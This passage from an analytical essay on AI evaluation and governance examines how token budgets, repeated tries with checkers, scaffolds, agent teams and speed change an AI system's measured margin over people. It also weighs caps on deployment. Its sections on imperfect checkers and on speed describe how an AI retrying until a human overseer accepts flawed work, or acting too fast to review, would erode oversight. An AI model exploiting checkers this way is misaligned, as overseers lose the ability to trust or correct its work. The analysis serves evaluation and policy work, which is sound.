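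Language models use extra computation by writing more tokens before they answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic much larger token budgets than testers usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
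| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the usual budgets for the two software tests were already large. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this and related work, suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming, mathematics and cyberattacks. More computation can therefore widen the margin in those domains and leave it unchanged in others.

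In cyberattacks, extra computation has a large effect. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the 80% time horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. On average, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a little over half. If a developer had promised to keep the horizon below 8 hours, the same models would have been within that limit at 2.5 million tokens but would have reached it at about 21 million.

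Too much thinking can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics, and their accuracy peaked at about 12,000 tokens. But a peak in one model is weak evidence about its successors. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets.

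### Repeated tries with a checker

Suppose a system has a 5% chance of solving a task on each try, and a checker can always recognize a correct solution. The chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If skilled people solve the task half the time, the system's success rate is 45 percentage points below theirs when it gets one try and 49 points above when it gets 100.

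Real checkers make mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for a system that hands in one of the accepted answers at random. Let p be the chance that a try is correct and f the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the chance that it accepts a given try is s = p + f(1 − p). After n tries, the system hands in a correct answer with probability

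(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

However many tries the system makes, this can't exceed p/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The table uses p = 5%.

| Tries | Perfect checker | Accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% | Accepts 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 39% | 33% | 19% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 84% | 51% | 21% |

The table also shows a risk to oversight. If a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, a system that tries once gets a wrong answer accepted about 5% of the time. With 100 tries, that rises to 49%, because the system keeps trying until an answer passes. If the checker is a human overseer, extra tries make the system better at the task but also much more likely to get bad work approved.

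The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. A 5% average could also mean that the system always solves 1 task in 20 and never solves the rest, in which case extra tries add nothing. Real systems fall in between. Iyengar reports that one small open model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, the model would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It solved 61%, because it almost always failed on about a third of them.

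The checker makes a large difference. With many more tries, the same model produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, letting models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not.

This kind of selection happens after training, so a KL budget that covers only training doesn't register it.

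### Tools and scaffolds

A model's scaffold determines which tools the model has, what it remembers and what happens after an error. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues ran the same models in several scaffolds. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 30% with a scaffold called PI and 57% with one called OpenHands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better with PI (60%) than with OpenHands (49%), so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. If skilled people solved 45% of these tasks, Claude Opus 5 would score 15 points below them with PI and 12 points above them with OpenHands.

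Small design choices can matter a great deal. PI sets no default time limit on commands, for example, and 34 runs across two benchmarks got stuck waiting for a command that never finished.

Other measurements also show large effects from scaffolds. Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of a set of software bugs with a simple scaffold, compared with 62% for the best public scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro when they used the same scaffold, but that changing the scaffold for one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, raised its score by 9.5 points.

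*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), however, compared three models in three scaffolds and found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, while the choice of model explained 2.7%. The scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with PI and 2.6 million with another scaffold. This matters to a developer who limits tokens, because a scaffold that halves the tokens a task needs has much the same effect as doubling the limit.

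Scaffolds might matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores on one benchmark for models in different scaffolds. The older GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23% to 39%, but those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73% to 78%. However, the stronger models had less room to improve on that test, and the newer Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 27 points on Li and colleagues' harder tasks.

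*Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a scaffold that raised an agent's average score but left it less able to solve harder problems. A tester therefore can't assume that the scaffold with the best average also brings out the most a model can do.

### Many copies working together

A team of AI agents can do better or much worse than one agent, even with the same total computation. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On web browsing, the best team scored 9% higher. On a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

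A team of agents has to split its computation between them and use some of it for messages, and each agent sees only part of the work. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That figure is a rough guide, since their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in results.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance often rises with the number of agents, peaks and then falls, while token use grows with the square of that number. On logical reasoning, one model's accuracy was 27% lower with eight agents than with one.

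Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence, and finds that this number sometimes has a fixed upper limit. For example, if the errors in any two copies' estimates have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 copies reduces the error only as much as averaging 4.8 independent estimates would, and no number of copies can do better than 5 independent estimates.

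All these experiments put several agents on one task. A hundred copies working on separate tasks need no coordination. They do a hundred times as much work as one copy, and somebody has to check all of it.

### Speed as a separate margin

An AI can overwhelm its reviewer without being any better at the work, as in the earlier example of the legal memos. If it makes decisions 50 times as fast as a person, a reviewer who used to have an hour for each decision now has 72 seconds.

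Speed also makes it harder to stop a system in time. If a supervisor needs ten minutes to notice a problem and intervene, an AI working at 50 times human speed will by then have done work that would take a person more than eight hours.

Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. But Ord points out that systems reaching human level by thinking for longer might be slower than people. On a fixed number of chips, a hundredfold increase in computation per task means running a hundredth as many copies, or having each copy take a hundred times as long. A developer with limited hardware therefore can't increase quality, speed and the number of copies together. More chips and more efficient models relax this constraint.

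### Capping the whole system

A developer could respond by limiting the system instead of the model, with caps on tokens, running time and the number of copies. There is good evidence that a token cap would restrict what a system can do. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

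A fixed cap becomes looser as models improve, though. On that 32-step simulated attack, AISI found that a model released in August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while one released in February 2026 completed an average of 9.8. The developer would have to retest each new model and probably lower the cap.

Users can also split a long task across several sessions, each within the cap, and pass a summary from one to the next. McFadyen and colleagues' agents already worked from summaries of their earlier steps when a run became too long. A cap therefore has to cover everything a customer does, and the company has to notice when one customer opens many accounts.

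The company that hosts a model controls the caps. It can count tokens, slow down responses and refuse to start more copies. But it also has a commercial reason to raise the caps, since customers pay for better results. In 2025 Ord noted that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions of its models that used the most computation. Caps on customers don't restrict the company's own use of the model.

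*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run AI models. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. But these methods depend on a cooperative host, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

If the weights are public, whoever owns or rents the hardware decides how many tokens, hours and copies to use, and the developer can't impose a cap. Cost still limits use. Ord argues that a model that needs a lot of computation per task is less attractive to people who want to run it at scale, even if the weights are free. Cost offers little protection against someone who needs only a few excellent results, such as information for making a weapon, because that person can spend heavily on each one. AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated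 attacks by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill.

The law has mostly limited training instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari notes that this threshold doesn't count the computation used to run the model. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much computation per task. However, the Act's accompanying code of practice requires developers to account for the computation used to run a model when they assess risk.

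Caps on deployment also don't limit what a model learns in training. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing with search and then learning to predict what the search would find. After many rounds, a model that had started with random moves played at professional level without search. A company that did the same with a language model could train the gains from long thinking into the model itself, and a cap on tokens would not remove them.

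### What a stated margin has to specify

"This model is 5 points better than professional programmers" is too vague to test. Besides the tasks and the human baseline, the claim has to specify:

- the version of the model, its scaffold and its tools
- the most tokens and time it can use on each task
- how many tries it gets, and who or what chooses between them
- how many copies work together, and how many run at once
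- how fast it works compared with the people who check it

Anyone who reports a margin also has to say who can change the computation, tools and number of copies. If only the host can, a tester can measure the margin at the limits the host sets. If anyone can, the relevant margin is the one at the most computation a user could afford, and that amount grows as computation gets cheaper. If the price of a token halved every year, someone who could afford 50 million tokens per task today could afford 1.6 billion in five years.
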